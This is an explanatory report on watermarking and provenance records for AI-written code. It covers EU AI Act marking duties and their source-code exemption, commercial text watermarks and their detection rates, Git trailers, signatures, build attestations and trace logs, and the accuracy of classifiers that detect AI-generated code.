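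### The objection to an unreadable mark

Some customers dislike paying for text that contains a pattern they can't read. TechRadar's *‘New models will mark AI-generated content from day one’* now has a headline quoting a prediction that Claude "is about to start hemorrhaging customers". Developers have a particular reason to object, because they are responsible for everything in their files and a watermark adds information that only a key holder can interpret.

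Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor its key contains anything about the user, the organisation or the conversation. The company also says the mark has a negligible effect on the code because it affects only arbitrary choices.

This answer addresses the fear of being traced, but customers have to take it on trust. Without the key, they can't tell a mark that identifies only Claude from one that also carries a customer number. Low entropy doesn't rule out such a number. A 200-token patch with 0.08 bits of entropy per token has 16 bits in total, enough in principle to distinguish 65,536 customers. Any edit could destroy a number packed that tightly, but a provider with the model and the exact context could read it from unedited code.

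### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI announced its own text watermark on 5 October 2026. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that the watermark applies to text from ChatGPT and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the European Union. API customers anywhere can choose to use it. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the system's name as textGrain.

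The reports differ on whether the watermark covers code. Bonk's (2026) headline, *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, includes code, while Southern and Abu-Fadel describe a watermark for text from a product that writes both text and code. Codex could mark its explanations but not its patches. The rollout was gradual, and TIMEWELL (2026), a company that follows the subject, could not confirm on 6 November that the mark had reached individual users.

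According to figures OpenAI has published, its text watermark detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, and changing a quarter of the words cuts detection to 17% (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (OpenAI, 2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. OpenAI is giving researchers access to the detector first.

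The 80% figure allows a rough estimate for code. If scores are normally distributed, it corresponds to an average z-score of about 3.2 at 200 tokens. If code gives a fifth as much signal per token and the detector counts every token equally, the same detection rate would take 25 times the length, or 5,000 tokens. At ten tokens per line, that is 500 lines, far longer than most bug fixes.

Google has been watermarking text the longest. Aaronson writes in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that SynthID runs in all of Google's Gemini text models, but that Google tightly restricts who can detect it. Opace, an agency, checked Google's pages on 30 October 2026 and found that the company's public checker accepts images, video and audio but not text. Neither account mentions code. A watermark applied during sampling would normally treat code like any other text, but a provider can switch it off for particular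 products.

### What EU law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form and make them detectable as AI-generated. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A provider that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

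The technical solution must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other providers' solutions, as far as is feasible for the type of content. This condition allows for predictable text, where no known watermark works well.

The law does not require providers to mark code. Guidelines adopted in July 2026 exclude source code from the marking requirement (European Commission, 2026). They define it as content in a programming, scripting, markup, query or configuration language that a computer is meant to interpret, compile or execute. Examples include database queries, JSON configuration, schemas and scripts. The guidelines also exclude output that passes only between machines and that no person sees.

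In the Commission's view, source code falls outside the aim of Article 50(2), which is to help people tell AI-generated content from other content and so protect them from deception. The law therefore exempts much of the output that is hardest to watermark, but for a reason unrelated to entropy.

For a code agent, the guidelines work out roughly as follows:

| What the agent writes | Duty to mark it | Reason |
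|---|---|---|
| Source code and configuration files | No | Source code is excluded |
| Reasoning between steps | No | It is an intermediate processing step |
| Web requests and similar actions | No | People are not meant to perceive them directly |
| Messages to other agents | No, if no person sees them | Purely machine-to-machine output is excluded |
| Comments inside code | Probably not | They may be an integral part of the code |
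| Explanations to the user | Yes, unless very short | They are ordinary text |
| A separate manual | Probably | It is text for people to read |
| Commit messages | Unclear | People read them, but the guidelines don't mention them |

Two further exceptions could matter inside a company. Providers don't have to mark strictly technical output, such as internal documentation, if only a limited group of professionals will see it and safeguards keep it inside the organisation. They also don't have to mark standard editing, such as corrections to grammar or formatting.

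The exclusions remove a duty and don't prohibit anything. A provider can still watermark code, as Anthropic does where the code leaves a choice.

### The Code of Practice

Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Anthropic puts the number of signatories at around 190. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that have agreed to the rules.

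Signatories must put an imperceptible watermark in everything except very short text. Free-form text, meaning text that can't carry metadata, must be watermarked if it is longer than 200 tokens, even though detection is less reliable at that length than in very long text. Files that can carry metadata need a digitally signed label as well as a watermark.

If source code counted as free-form text, the 200-token limit would be about 20 lines of code. The limit matters more for the text that accompanies the code. An agent that fixes a small bug may explain the fix in a paragraph of under 200 tokens, in which case none of its output has to carry a mark.

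Signatories must also provide a free detector, although small providers may charge heavy users. Signatories may restrict a detector for free-form text to verified experts while its results remain unreliable, so Anthropic and OpenAI can comply without letting the public check text. Anyone who runs a check can ask for a signed result with a timestamp and a hash of the text (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does). A reviewer could keep this as evidence of what the detector reported, though it would not make the detector more accurate.

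### Comments and documentation

Under the guidelines, source code "may also include" natural-language comments that form an integral part of it, but the guidelines do not define "integral", so the boundary between code and ordinary text remains unclear.

When the guidelines were still a draft, the law firm William Fry thought the exclusion probably covered comments and docstrings but not separate documentation or explanations, and it warned providers not to assume a blanket exemption. A commentary from Conventus Law, which discusses tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, also treats comments within code as exempt and README files, the introductory pages of software projects, as not exempt.

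A one-line comment about how a date parser handles two-digit years is clearly part of the code. A docstring is harder to classify, because documentation software can copy it onto a public website, where people read it as ordinary text. A programming notebook may have several pages of explanation between short pieces of code. In each case, whether the words are exempt could depend on where they appear.

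The reference to markup languages is also a problem because README files are often in Markdown and web pages are in HTML, both of which computers interpret. On a literal reading, a provider could avoid marking a news article by having the model write it as HTML. That would defeat the purpose of Article 50(2), so a court would probably ask whether the content is meant for people or for a computer. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation.

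The uncertainty matters little for Claude, because Anthropic marks all of its text output. It matters more to a provider that wants to switch the watermark off in code, because the provider's software would have to detect, while the model is writing, whether the next sentence is part of a program.

### Records beside the code

A record of authorship can be stored outside the code, so it works even when the model had no choice about what to write. A 256-bit hash identifies a file equally well whether the model's output had 16 bits of entropy or 1,000. However, the record and the code can become separated.

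Most software projects use Git, which stores each change as a commit with a message. The simplest record is a trailer, a line at the end of that message:

```text
Fix parsing of two-digit years

Co-authored-by: Example Agent <agent@example.com>
```

Coding agents such as Claude Code can automatically add a trailer to a commit message, but anyone can type one, and Git doesn't check whether it is true. A trailer is useful when developers are honest and want to know later which changes an agent helped with.

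Signing a commit makes tampering detectable. Git collects a hash of the project's files, the identity of the previous commit, the author's name and the message, including any trailer. The developer's software signs this information with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If even one character of the code or the trailer is changed afterwards, the check fails.

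A commit's signature shows who controlled the signing key but not who wrote the code. If an agent on a developer's computer signs with the developer's key, its commits look the same as the developer's own. A company can give each agent its own key, which is more informative, but a person with access to that key could still use it to sign human-written code.

When a build system turns source code into a finished program, it can sign a build attestation, a statement that gives the program's hash, the commit it came from and the steps used. A customer can then trace the program back to that commit. The attestation doesn't identify who wrote the source code, so it helps establish authorship only if the commit itself has a reliable record of its author.

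The software that runs an agent can keep a trace record of which lines each edit added, which model wrote them and which conversation they came from. Unlike a trailer, which covers a whole commit, this record can separate an agent's lines from a person's within one file. Line numbers shift as people edit, so the record may also store a hash of each block of lines. The hash still matches if the block moves, but not if it is reformatted. Unless a trusted party signs the record, it is only as trustworthy as the software that made it.

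Finally, the model's provider can log the model's output and later search the log for a piece of code. The Code of Practice allows this as an optional addition to watermarking, but not as a substitute. The log must be limited to output, and customers must control what it contains and how long the provider keeps it. It would therefore not be enough for the replay checks in the previous section, which also need the prompts and the random seeds.

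| Record | What it proves | How it is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Commit trailer | Someone, or some tool, claimed that an agent helped | A developer disables it, edits the message or copies the code without its history |
| Signed commit | A key holder signed this exact commit | Combining or reordering commits creates new ones, which need new signatures |
| Build attestation | A particular build system made this program from this commit | Someone rebuilds the program elsewhere or distributes it without the attestation |
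| Agent trace record | The agent's software recorded these lines as the agent's | Later edits change the lines, or nobody shares the record with the code |
| Provider log | The provider's model produced this text | The provider deletes the entry, or edits prevent a match |

Entropy still affects how much a match in a log proves. Predictable code, such as a standard loop, is easy to record, but a later match is almost worthless as evidence that the agent wrote it, because a person or another model could have written the same lines. A match for a long file with unusual names is strong evidence.

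### Tracing a fault to its author

Suppose a customer finds that a program reads the year 30 as 1930, and the company wants to know whether an agent wrote the faulty line. With a full set of records, it could proceed like this:

1. The build attestation identifies the commit from which the build system made the program.
2. Git's history shows which earlier commit last changed the faulty line.
3. The signature on that commit shows whether the message and files are intact, and whose key signed them.
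4. The trailer says that an agent helped with the commit.
5. The trace record attributes the line to the agent and gives the conversation.
6. The provider's log, if it still exists, confirms that the model produced the line in that conversation.

These steps work however predictable the line was, but only if someone kept the records. If the company merges the agent's commits into one and discards the originals, step 2 leads to the combined commit, whose trailer no longer shows which lines came from the agent. If a developer pasted the code from a chat window, there may be no trace record. If another project copies the function, its maintainers start with only the text.

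A dishonest contributor can leave out the records that identify agent-written code. A commit trailer takes seconds to delete, and if the commit is unsigned, there is no trace of what was removed. Even projects that require signatures can't ensure that contributors truthfully report who wrote each line. Metadata therefore works best inside organisations that control the whole process. A watermark is one of the few signals that can stay in copied code, but it is weak in a short patch.

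### Classifiers for unmarked code

When code has no watermark or record, a reviewer can use a classifier, which looks for statistical patterns that distinguish AI-generated code from human code. The classifier needs neither a key nor the provider's cooperation. The Code of Practice calls this forensic detection and makes it optional, because such detectors were not considered mature enough to meet the law's requirements when the Code was published.

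Ashkenazi and colleagues' detector, which estimates the task the code was written for and then measures the code's entropy conditioned on that task, had an average AUROC of 0.92. That is good for ranking files but not for accusing individual programmers. If the scores of human and generated code follow normal distributions with the same spread, the detector would catch about 37% of generated files while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written ones.

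If an agent wrote 1,000 of 10,000 files, the classifier at that setting would flag 367 of the agent's files and 90 human ones, so about one flagged file in five would be a mistake. If 5% false positives were allowed, it would flag 634 of the agent's files but also 450 human ones.

Classifiers could perform worse on new agents because they are trained on code from the models available at the time. The tests also used short programming exercises, which differ from patches to existing projects. An agent that copies a project's conventions removes some of the style differences a classifier could use.

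A hybrid detector combines a classifier's score with a watermark detector's. The SWE-bench test, in which the settings that preserved most of the agent's ability had a mean AUROC of 0.612, allows an estimate of how much the watermark adds. If the two scores are independent and normally distributed, the best combination gives each a weight in proportion to how well it separates the two groups:

| Detector | AUROC | Caught at 5% false positives | Caught at 1% false positives |
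|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark alone | 0.612 | 11% | 3% |
| Classifier alone | 0.92 | 63% | 37% |
| Both | 0.924 | 65% | 38% |

These are calculations, and the two AUROC figures come from different kinds of code. They suggest that a weak watermark adds very little to a good classifier and somewhat more to a poor one. For example, it would raise a classifier's AUROC from 0.70 to about 0.72.

Flagging a file when either detector flags it is a worse way to combine them, because the false positives add up. If each detector has a 1% false positive rate, the combination would flag almost 2% of human-written files.

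The watermark is more useful when a reviewer can examine many patches from the same source. A classifier tends to repeat its mistakes, so it may keep flagging a programmer whose tidy style resembles a model's. Watermark errors on unmarked code come from chance agreement between the code and a secret key. These errors mostly differ from patch to patch, so they largely cancel out over many patches.
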